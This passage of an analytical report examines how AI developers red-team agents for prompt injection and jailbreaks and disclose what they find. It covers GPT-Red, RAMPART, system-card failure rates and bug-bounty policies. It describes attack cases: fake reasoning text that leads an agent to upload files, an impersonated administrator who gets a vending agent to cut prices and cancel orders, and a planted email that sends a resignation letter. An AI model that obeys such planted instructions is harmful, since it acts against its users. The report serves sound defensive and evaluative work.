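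RAMPART can also repeat a test and pass the agent if it behaves safely in a large enough share of runs, such as the 80% in Microsoft's example. The original hostile email worked in 6 of 50 runs, so the assistant was safe in 88% and would have passed this test before any fix. A team guarding invoices would presumably set a stricter threshold, but a claim that a product "passes its RAMPART tests" means little without the threshold and the number of runs. With ten runs, an agent that is unsafe 30% of the time would have about a 38% chance of passing the 80% test.

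Microsoft has used RAMPART on reported flaws in its own products. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the red team's founder, told Help Net Security that the company's AI incident response team took one reported vulnerability, generated 100 variants of it and tested how potent each one was. Engineers then applied fixes and used RAMPART to check them. He said work that would have taken experts weeks now took hours. CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents* reports that he condensed "a week's worth" of manual work into hours, so the size of the saving is a bit uncertain.

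The 100 variants are the only count in this account, and it comes from an interview, since Microsoft's announcement has no figures from internal use. Siva Kumar didn't name the product or say how many times each variant was run or what share worked before and after the fix. A customer would want to know that share, because a fix that stops 99 of the 100 variants is a great improvement but still leaves one that an attacker can use.

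Clarity is meant for use before anyone has written code. It prompts a team to state what problem it is solving and what could go wrong, and uses several AI reviewers to look for failures from different angles, such as security and human error. Microsoft says it built Clarity because the most expensive safety failures it sees almost always come from a design decision that nobody questioned, such as giving an agent a tool it didn't need. Clarity saves the answers as text files next to the product's code, including the failures the team foresaw, the options it considered and its reasons for choosing one.

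For the email assistant, those files might explain why the company decided that a customer's click was a good enough last defence. If published, they would be an excellent record of an accepted risk, but a company that keeps its code private will keep them private too.

*Microsoft открыла инструмент, который находит дыры и риски в ИИ-агентах* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that in September 2026 Microsoft linked Clarity to several newer tools in a single command. Clarity proposes ways an agent might fail, a second tool turns them into tests, a third writes rules that block dangerous actions, and the agent takes the same tests again. Microsoft demonstrated this on a billing assistant that was supposed to serve one customer's account. The assistant initially disclosed another customer's records in 12 of 40 relevant conversations, or 30%. A new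 rule blocked any tool call with the wrong account number, and the rate fell to 5.9%. The assistant also stopped refusing legitimate requests in the test set, which matters because an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

This example includes a success rate, a fix and a retest, the three things most often missing from Microsoft's case studies. However, the assistant was a demonstration, like the one in the team's memory-poisoning experiment. The 5.9% retest figure also needs its own denominator, because no whole number of conversations out of 40 gives that percentage, though two out of 34 would.

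### The paid version

Microsoft also builds PyRIT into a commercial service, the AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its platform for developing AI applications. Microsoft (2025) announced a public preview of new features that test agents as well as models, with more than 20 attack strategies and a version that needs no programming. The service adds some of the features that the Cloud Security Alliance found missing from the free tool. It creates imitation databases and password stores containing fake secrets, hides instructions in the documents an agent reads, and checks the agent's tool calls as well as its replies. Customers can compare results over time on a dashboard.

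The announcement quotes an executive at Blue Yonder, a customer, who credits the service with catching risks before they became costly incidents. It doesn't include the number of risks caught or any results for Microsoft's own agents. Microsoft has a commercial interest in PyRIT becoming the standard tool, and more than a hundred people from outside the company have contributed to the code. Neither fact makes the free version less useful to a small company.

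### Anthropic's attack dataset

Anthropic's 2022 release, unlike PyRIT, was a dataset rather than a tool. It contained the 38,961 attacks that crowdworkers had made on the company's models, and Anthropic published it with a paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, so that others could analyse the attacks and learn from them. Each record includes the conversation, the model's size and training method, and the attacker's own rating of how well the attack worked.

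Anthropic's attack dataset lets outsiders calculate results for themselves, which PyRIT's code alone does not. They can compare models of different sizes, read the conversations behind an average and decide whether they agree with the ratings. For example, they can check Anthropic's report that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend.

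The release was easier for Anthropic than a similar one would be today, because the embarrassing conversations were with research models from before the company sold a chatbot. People typed the attacks into a chat window, so the dataset contains nothing like an instruction hidden in a stranger's message. Someone testing an email agent could still replay the attacks to look for offensive replies.

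### GPT-Red

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to break its other models, mainly through prompt injection. OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the company's red-teaming models as "internal-only", and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) also calls GPT-Red an internal system. OpenAI published the training method, a selection of attacks and many results in the post and in a longer paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), but neither the post nor the paper's main text provides the full set of attacks.

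GPT-Red and a defending model train against each other. Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as searching a mailbox, and a place where an attacker could plausibly insert something, such as the body of one email. GPT-Red receives a goal, which might be to get the defender to send a password to an outside address. It tries drafts on the defender, revises them based on the results and submits one. Automatic checks throw out attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing files a real attacker couldn't reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it had for the equivalent training stage of its recent commercial models.

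GPT-Red produced one attack that was new to OpenAI. It wrote a fake search result in the style of the defender's private reasoning, including a made-up rule that the defender must upload certain files. GPT-5.1 treated the text as its own reasoning and tried to upload an internal folder, while GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red's attacks, ignored it. Wallace and colleagues print eight randomly chosen attacks, with the replies of an older model and GPT-5.6 side by side.

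In OpenAI's copy of a 2025 prompt injection contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Practice against the target seems to explain part of the gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could try drafts on the defender first. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider.

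The results for GPT-5.6 vary enormously with the test.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeed | OpenAI |
| GPT-Red in the copied contest | Under 4% succeed | Wallace and colleagues |
| Fake-reasoning attacks | About 4% succeed | Wallace and colleagues |
| Attacks and tasks kept out of training | Model succeeds in just over 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the set | Wallace and colleagues |

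Read alone, the first row suggests that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem, while the last suggests that GPT-5.6 was still quite easy to attack. The last row is a deliberately hard test, and Wallace and colleagues warn that ambiguous cases and grading errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible. Even so, OpenAI published the unflattering range for a model it was selling, which none of Microsoft's tool releases does. OpenAI also said that GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5, which is important for anyone still using one of them.

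OpenAI kept GPT-Red apart from its products because it had deliberately trained malicious abilities into the model and didn't want hostile people to have them. This is a stronger case for secrecy than Microsoft would have had with PyRIT, because PyRIT's users have to supply the attacking model and much of the skill, while a copy of GPT-Red would provide both. OpenAI was less worried about people copying the method. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers, said that training such an attacker from the published idea was "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*. Most people couldn't afford the computing power alone.

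The stated reason doesn't fully explain why OpenAI withholds the attacks themselves. Publishing all of them would endanger people who use older models, but OpenAI could share the ones GPT-5.6 now resists with vetted researchers, an option the post doesn't discuss.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on another company's product, an AI agent by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator, cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell also for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were still being tested when it published the case.

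GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on prompt injection in text. In its prompt injection training, it could usually change only one tool result or a small set of files at a time. The low rates in the table are therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed by spreading an instruction across a week of harmless-looking emails.

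## Failure rates in system cards

Customers who want to know how often a product fails have to look in its system card, and the contents vary widely by developer. Anthropic publishes the most. Its 212-page card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, breaks down prompt injection results by surface, the kind of environment an agent works in, such as a code repository or a web browser. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the card also gives separate results for one attempt and for 200, with and without safeguards. No attack worked in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts worked when the model operated a computer through its screen.

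Anthropic's May card for Opus 4.8 covered four surfaces. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked the browser agent in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, and the coding agent in 7.03% and 2.09%. Anthropic acknowledged that the coding result was worse than for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, have much the same layout. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the November card for the next version heading by heading, and prompt injection again has its own section.

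OpenAI published much less until the summer. In April, its GPT-5.5 card gave one prompt-injection score, 0.963, for known attacks against connectors (links between the model and services such as email). In August, it added more results to the GPT-5.6 card, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave rates for both an internal attacker and an outside one. The company's launch overview describes the model only as "significantly more robust to prompt injections".

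In its Gemini 3 card, Google claims "increased resistance to prompt injections" and describes improvements over earlier models, but VentureBeat found no absolute success rates in the card. Google's separate safety framework report doesn't cover prompt injection. Meta tested its guardrails rather than a product. According to VentureBeat, two of Meta's open-source defences together cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks.

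Anthropic publishes its failure rates. OpenAI largely withheld its own until August, and Google leaves them out of its Gemini 3 documents. Anthropic has, however, published a rate for a Google model, listing Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2% within 15 attempts on an outside benchmark.

### The cards from July to September 2026

Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack competitions, supplies several of the tests below. Its Shade program refines attacks using search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Where a cell has two results, the first was measured without Anthropic's extra defences against prompt injection and the second with them.

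| Model and surface | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards | Result and unit | Regression stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding | Shade, older version | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Off, then on | 9.26%, then 2.05% of attempts; 31, then 18 scenarios | Weaker than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 |
| Fable 5.1, coding | Shade, stronger version | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Off, then on | 56.87%, then 12.80% of attempts; 38, then 36 scenarios | Sonnet 5 stronger with safeguards off |
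| Fable 5.1, computer use | Shade | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Off, then on | 0.07% of attempts and 2 scenarios both times | None |
| Fable 5.1, browser | Attacks by professional red-teamers | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | Off, then on | 2.64%, then 0% of attempts; 10, then 0 scenarios | Sonnet 5 stronger with safeguards off |
| Opus 5, browser | Attacks by professional red-teamers | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Off, then on | 3.70%, then 0% of attempts; 11, then 0 scenarios | Sonnet 5 stronger with safeguards off |
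| Fable 5.1, coding, tools and computer use | Fixed set of 1,804 attacks | 1, then 15 | Off | 0.1%, then 1.0% chance of at least one success | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect injection | GPT-Red, OpenAI's internal attacker | Average per query | Not specified | 99.79% of attacks resisted | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, coding, tools and computer use | Fixed set of 1,810 attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% chance of at least one success | None |

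In the Fable 5.1 rows, "off" means that Anthropic's general filters for dangerous hacking and biology requests were still running, and those filters matter a lot.

These cards fill in far more of the ten-item record than any lessons paper does. The main gaps are how much effort each attack took, how severe the failures were and what the company did about them. Anthropic comes closest to filling these gaps in the browser test, where it checked by hand that every successful attack was in a low-severity scenario and says it is working on mitigations.

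### Successes and failures, attempts and scenarios

OpenAI reports a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which is the share of attacks the model resisted. The previous model scored 0.998. The score fell by only 3.5 percentage points, but the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, so attacks worked about 18 times as often. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI didn't present the change as a regression.

In September, OpenAI reported that robustness on a different test rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, to 99.79% for Astra. Failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18, which OpenAI rightly called "a substantial improvement". By the same standard, the April result was a substantial decline, because failures rose by about the same factor.

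Anthropic publishes attack success rates both per attempt and per scenario. A scenario, such as one version of a hostile email, counts as broken if at least one attempt works. Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser without safeguards succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and 81 of 129 scenarios (63%). The per-attempt rate is more useful for estimating how many people a mass email would harm, and the per-scenario rate for judging whether a persistent attacker could get into a particular system.

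The ranking of two models can depend on whether failures are counted by attempt or by scenario. In Anthropic's September computer-use test, Opus 5 failed in 0.18% of attempts and Fable 5.1 in 0.07%. But Opus 5's five failures were all in one scenario, while Fable 5.1's two were in separate scenarios, so Fable 5.1 did worse by scenario. Anthropic rightly treats the difference as noise.

### Repeated attempts

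Several tests measure the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. The earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which can be badly wrong according to the published figures.

| Test without injection safeguards | Success at one attempt | *k* | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
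| Opus 5, computer use, July | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark, July | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If each attack had an independent 17.8% chance of succeeding, Opus 4.6 would have less than a one in 10 quadrillion chance of withstanding 200 attacks. In the test, it withstood them 21.4% of the time, roughly the rate expected for eight independent attacks.

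A likely explanation is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14. Suppose attacks never succeed in three scenarios and succeed in about 23% of attempts in each of the other 11. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 17.8%, and after 200 attempts, attacks have succeeded in practically all of the 11 and none of the three. The real rates probably don't divide so neatly, but if attempts within each scenario are independent and scenarios vary in difficulty, putting the average into the formula overstates the risk from repeated attempts.

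The Opus 5 row is an extreme case. Its 0.54% is about 15 successful attacks in 2,800 attempts, all in a single scenario, but the formula spreads them over the whole test. The formula fits Fable 5.1, which had five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, probably because attacks succeeded so rarely that no scenario came close to failing every time.

The same correction applies to the invented email assistant. At 12% per attempt, the formula predicted a 72% chance that a stranger would get the invoice within ten emails. But only three of the five versions of the email ever worked. If each of those three worked 20% of the time, a stranger who picked one of the five at random and sent it ten times would have about a 54% chance. Switching versions after a few failures would improve those odds, so an attacker who learns can do better or worse than the formula predicts.

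Small tests also produce imprecise failure rates. If the Opus 4.6 result was 11 of 14 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 95%. VentureBeat reports 57.1% at 200 attempts with safeguards on, which would be eight of 14. The safeguards therefore seem to have prevented failures in three scenarios, too few to estimate their effect precisely.

### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

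With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, combines probes that scan incoming material for planted instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

As with the retest of the hostile email, the true failure rate in the July test could still be above zero. The upper bound at 95% confidence is about 2.3%, the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^129 = 0.05. In the September test, the 110 scenarios without a failure give a slightly weaker bound of 2.7%. Counting the 1,290 attempts in July separately would lower that test's bound to 0.23%, but ten attempts on the same web page are hardly independent.

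Even 2.3% holds only if the scenarios are independent and representative of what customers will meet. Anthropic selected environments in which the model was certain to see the attack, so the test is harsher than ordinary browsing in that respect. But the attacks may have been somewhat out of date. In July Anthropic called the evaluation adaptive. In September it dropped the word and explained that the attacks came from tests against an older model, Opus 4.7, and that it then applied them to the newer ones. If it produced the July set the same way, nobody had tailored an attack to Opus 5 or to auto mode.

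A customer can therefore apply the bound only to more attacks of the same kind. Auto mode can fail even against those, since one got through it against Fable 5 in September.

Safeguards can also improve while the model stays the same. In May, Opus 4.8 with safeguards had a browser failure rate of 0.5%. In July, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.08% with auto mode. The rate without safeguards was 31.5% both times, so the gain must have come from the defences around the model or the way Anthropic ran them.

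### Stronger attackers

Developers can get better at resisting a fixed set of attacks without improving against others. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security". Its figures for Opus 5 are the best evidence of this, and they also show that even an adaptive attacker becomes outdated.

In July, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of coding attempts against Opus 5, and at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on the same test, and at least once in 27 scenarios, an increase that did not come from a better attacker. Gray Swan had meanwhile trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. That version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, and at least once in all 40 scenarios.

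The first increase, from 0.56% to 2.68%, happened because Anthropic's September tests were the first to include a fallback to an older model. When a request to Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 looks like dangerous hacking, a filter can pass it to Opus 4.8, which answers instead. In those tests, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the valid requests meant for Opus 5. Sonnet 5, which has no such fallback, stayed at about 0.3%.

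The effect was larger for Fable 5.1. Against the stronger attacker, about 64% of its requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came from those requests, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard meant to stop people from misusing the model for hacking had made the product easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how the filters interact.

Fable 5.1 itself may still be vulnerable. The filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models, which could make its attacks suit Opus 4.8 better. But customers get the combination, so the relevant figure for them is 56.87%, or 12.80% if their product runs the probes.

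Anthropic considers the stronger test "highly permissive", because the attacker practises on the exact scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers don't know the target's set-up, and repeated attempts might get them caught. This is a fair reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast, though it is more convincing for a bank's private assistant than for a coding tool that anyone can install and practise on. Anthropic will use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on, although this makes its products look worse.

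### Dropped tests and corrected figures

Companies change their tests often, which makes it hard to follow a product's record over time. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have dropped tests that their models nearly always passed.

- Anthropic stopped reporting direct prompt injection, where the user types the attack, with Opus 4.6. VentureBeat accepts its argument that the indirect kind matters more to businesses.
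- Anthropic retired Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark when it released Sonnet 5, because Claude models had been near the maximum for several releases. Anthropic introduced a new benchmark with that model.
- OpenAI dropped its "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling" tests by the time of the Astra card, for the same reason.
- Anthropic cut its browser test from 129 scenarios to 110 between July and September, and doesn't explain the cut in its description of the test.

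It makes sense to drop a test that every model passes, because it can no longer show which model is better. But "Connectors" was the test on which GPT-5.5 had slipped to 0.963 in April. OpenAI describes the test as saturated, which suggests that later models recovered, but the Astra card has no score to confirm this.

There is also a gap in the results from human attackers, as opposed to automated ones. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran a one-week bug bounty in which outsiders attacked the live model. In July the bounty for Opus 5 was "still being set up", and the prompt injection section of the September card has no bounty results either.

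Anthropic also published a correction to its July results. Gray Swan had run tests labelled "without thinking" in which the newer models could still reason before acting, because a default setting had changed. The July card reported that Opus 5 failed in 0.39% of computer-use attempts without thinking and 0.54% with it. The September figures are 3.57% without thinking and 0.18% with it, though the fallback may account for some of the change. A developer who relied on the July card and switched thinking off to save money would have been running a much weaker agent than the card suggested.

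Even when a company doesn't drop any tests, its summary can favour one result over another. In June, Anthropic highlighted that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 for vetted users, had the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark. In the browser test a month later, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 without safeguards in 29.7% of attempts, compared with 5.9% for the earlier Mythos Preview in May. The June summary did call the model "broadly comparable" to its predecessors overall, and no attack worked with auto mode on.

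### One benchmark for two companies

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark comes closest to allowing a direct comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan built it with government institutes and several developers, using attacks submitted to its competitions that worked across different models. By September, Anthropic's version had 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's had 1,810, drawn from competitions in the first half of the year.

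Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and 8.5% against Astra. The comparison probably favours OpenAI slightly, because Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards on and Fable 5.1 without its prompt injection defences. There may also be a bias the other way, because models that competitors attacked directly tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, since the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic leaves such models out of its comparison for this reason.

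The figures also depend on the edition of the benchmark. In July, Anthropic reported a 2.0% chance of failure within 15 attempts for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark, and the rates for the same two models were 4.8% and 27.0%. Comparing Astra's 8.5% with Sol's July figure instead of its September one would understate OpenAI's progress.

Between Sol and Astra, failures fell 18-fold on OpenAI's internal test but about threefold on Gray Swan's benchmark. Repeated attempts explain little of the gap, because a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would give only about 3% over 15 independent attempts, well below 8.5%. A more plausible explanation is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and then tests them with GPT-Red's attacks, which Astra should therefore resist especially well.

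The two tests even disagree about which GPT-5.6 model is safest.

| Model | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts, July |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna is the safest of the three by OpenAI's figures, which TechRepublic reported, but easily the most vulnerable by Gray Swan's. The gaps in OpenAI's figures are small and may not mean much, while those in Gray Swan's are large. I expect a buyer who saw only OpenAI's figures to choose badly.

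OpenAI reports a third result for Sol under alignment instead of robustness, so it is easy to miss. Testers gave the model a browsing task on a machine with a simulated message board, where posts urged agents to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. Still, the test is close to what most people would call prompt injection, and the rate is more than ten times the 3.77% in the prompt injection results.

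### Jailbreaks

OpenAI tests jailbreaks on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the finished product. One test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI had attacker models such as GPT-Red write these prompts to break earlier GPT models. Half come from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI kept out of training. Astra refuses at high rates, but as OpenAI notes, the older models were bound to look worse because the prompts were designed to beat them.

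In OpenAI's other test, an attacker converses with the model and adapts to its answers. OpenAI reports how the model performs as the attacker's budget grows. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, which is a demanding measure when *n* is large. OpenAI reports that Astra also improved on its predecessors in this test, against attackers quite different from those used in training.

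Anthropic's figures on misuse mostly concern plain harmful requests, which are easier to refuse than jailbreaks. Its testers ran 61 malicious coding prompts ten times each on Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser filters, and the model refused 90.3%. It also helped with 98.4% of legitimate security tasks, so it wasn't refusing everything. When operating a computer, it refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks, down from 93.75% for Opus 5, and Anthropic states the drop in the card. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity" for Fable 5.1, but this doesn't indicate how many less severe ones it found.

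The rates reported for the same model can also differ between cards. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the malicious coding prompts in July's card and 83.6% in September's. Anthropic attributes the difference to changes in the evaluation.

### Products and the bare interface

The 0.5% browser figure for Opus 4.8 came from Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, two Anthropic products with the full set of safeguards. VentureBeat reports that developers who build on the programming interface (API) get the model without those safeguards, and it advises buyers to confirm in writing which number applies to their integration.

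The email company from the earlier example would be in this position if it built its assistant on Opus 4.8 through the API. It would start from a rate without safeguards and have to lower it with its own mail filter and confirmation step. Anthropic has not tested that filter. The 31.5% would also be only a rough guide, because it describes a browser agent and the company sells one that reads email.

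Some of Anthropic's own customers also use a setup that the published rates don't cover. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, whether or not the customer has turned on auto mode, so the "without safeguards" rate describes a version of Cowork that nobody can use. Anthropic includes it to show what the model does alone. The other rate is for auto mode, which uses both the probes and the action classifier. A Cowork customer who leaves auto mode off has the probes without the classifier, and the browser results for Fable 5.1 include no rate for that setup. The rate is presumably between 0% and 2.64%.

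## Specific vulnerabilities and unfixed problems

A failure rate measures how often a kind of attack succeeds, but it doesn't identify any particular flaw. Software companies deal with individual flaws through coordinated disclosure, and AI companies use the same procedure for some of theirs. The finder reports a flaw privately to the company and keeps quiet while the company confirms it and prepares a fix. Once the fix is out, both sides can publish. The finder gets credit, and the flaw gets a number in a public catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so everyone can refer to it the same way.

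This worked well for a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, Claude Code's list of safe commands was too broad, so an attacker who could add text to the agent's input could make it read a file and send the contents over the network without asking the user. The entry includes a severity score of 7.1 out of 10, the first safe version and a credit. Most users received the fix automatically.

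That flaw and the video-processing flaw in Microsoft's lessons paper each had a definite cause, were in software with version numbers, and were something one company could repair. Many weaknesses in AI models don't fit this description.

### Where the procedure breaks down

A jailbreak may have no single fix. A company can block the exact prompt reported, but an attacker can reword it. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and need protections that limit them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say they think companies overstate how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.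 They point out that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. This is a good reason to report jailbreaks, though these defences may not block the next class.

Jailbreaks are also hard to grade. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking help, and noted that no agreed scale existed. The draft compares what a jailbreak provides with what attackers can already do. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell before anyone else did in 2021 would have been serious, but one that gets a model to find it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. The score also rises if the technique is easy to obtain, so publishing a jailbreak can increase its severity score.

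The same attack may work on models from several companies. In ordinary software, the CERT Coordination Center has handled such cases since 1988 by passing reports to every affected company and arranging a common embargo. Similar coordination for AI is only beginning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026 to send reports of AI flaws into the Center's process. The tool depends on developers choosing to take part.

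When a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can change it overnight, and customers may never know that it was vulnerable. OpenAI (2025) generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its servers. CVE notices are mainly used to get people to install updates, and customers of a cloud service have nothing to install. But they also have no record of what was wrong, and no version number to check if a later change brings the flaw back.

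Finally, an attack on a language model may work only some of the time. OpenAI (2026) runs a public Safety Bug Bounty that accepts prompt injection against its agents if the attack works at least 50% of the time. The invented hostile email would not qualify, because its six successes were spread over three versions and even the best version worked at most four times in ten. A threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but an attacker who can send thousands of emails doesn't need a 50% success rate.

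OpenAI's CVE policy covers only flaws discovered outside the company's standard internal security processes, and it excludes jailbreaks no matter who finds them. The policy would therefore provide for a public record of a flaw in OpenAI's desktop software if an outsider found it, but not if the company's own testers did.

### A class of weakness and an instance of it

A company can admit that its products are vulnerable to a class of attack, such as prompt injection, without disclosing a particular attack that works on a particular product. The admission helps customers decide what to trust an agent with, while details of a particular attack let them check whether they were exposed and whether the fix works.

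Companies sometimes admit that a problem exists without giving its details. In the May 2026 terms of its public bug bounty, Anthropic told researchers that it was working on a broad fix for ways around Claude Code's permission prompt, the step where a user approves a command. It still welcomed reports, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the coming fix covered them. Users who found this note would learn that there were known ways around an important safeguard, but not how many there were or how to tell whether someone had used one against them.

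### The resignation letter

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI admits that prompt injection remains an unsolved problem and describes one specific attack. Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode that clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a language model to attack it, using a method much like the one it later used for GPT-Red. After each practice attempt, this model could read the agent's private reasoning. Outside attackers can't, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do.

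In the published example, an attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, treats it as an order and sends the resignation letter instead.

OpenAI published this in December 2025, after releasing an update with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. Coordinated disclosure usually follows this order, although here the finder and the vendor were the same company. OpenAI also said that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

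Beyond that one email and the general admission, the post gives much less detail. OpenAI describes a "new class" of attacks, some with strategies that neither its human testers nor outside reports had produced. It doesn't say how many attacks were found, how often they worked, or what share still worked after the update. An update that stopped 95% of working attacks would leave two if the attacker had found 40, and 200 if it had found 4,000. The post is compatible with either, and with an update that stopped far fewer than 95%.

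OpenAI's agents are designed to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email, and OpenAI advises users to read these requests carefully. It doesn't explain whether the resignation letter in the example got past the confirmation step or whether the test ran without it. This is probably the most important missing detail for users who rely on confirmation requests.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* calls the resignation example hypothetical. OpenAI presents it as a real exploit that its attacker found, and labels a different example, about tax documents, as hypothetical. CyberScoop also notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned earlier the same month that prompt injection might never be fully mitigated. Security specialists therefore learned little from OpenAI's admission, but OpenAI also advised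 ordinary Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to avoid broad requests, such as asking it to review their email and do whatever is necessary.

### What 264 vendors accept

Outsiders can report flaws only if companies are willing to receive them. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle such reports. They took the vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research company, then searched bug bounty platforms, the vendors' websites and the files in which websites list security contacts. They found policies for 168 vendors and no reporting channel for the other 96.

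Only 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues divided those vendors' policies into 422 passages and coded them by theme. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team also used archived versions of the policies to trace 205 changes between 2018 and 2025.

They sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles:

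- Proactive (46 vendors) means that the vendor explains how to report AI flaws. Nine of these actively encourage reports, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Another 29 add AI to their ordinary rules, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, send AI problems to a separate channel without a reward.
- Silent (115 vendors) means that the vendor accepts security reports but its policy doesn't mention AI.
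- Restrictive (103 vendors) means that the vendor rejects AI reports or has no channel at all.

The label "restrictive" is a bit misleading, because 96 of the 103 vendors in that group had no channel for reports, and only seven explicitly refused AI reports. Many of those without a channel may be young companies that haven't set up a security process yet. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a programming agent, had such a policy but had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code.

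The policies that did mention AI were much more willing to accept some weaknesses than others.

| Weakness | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
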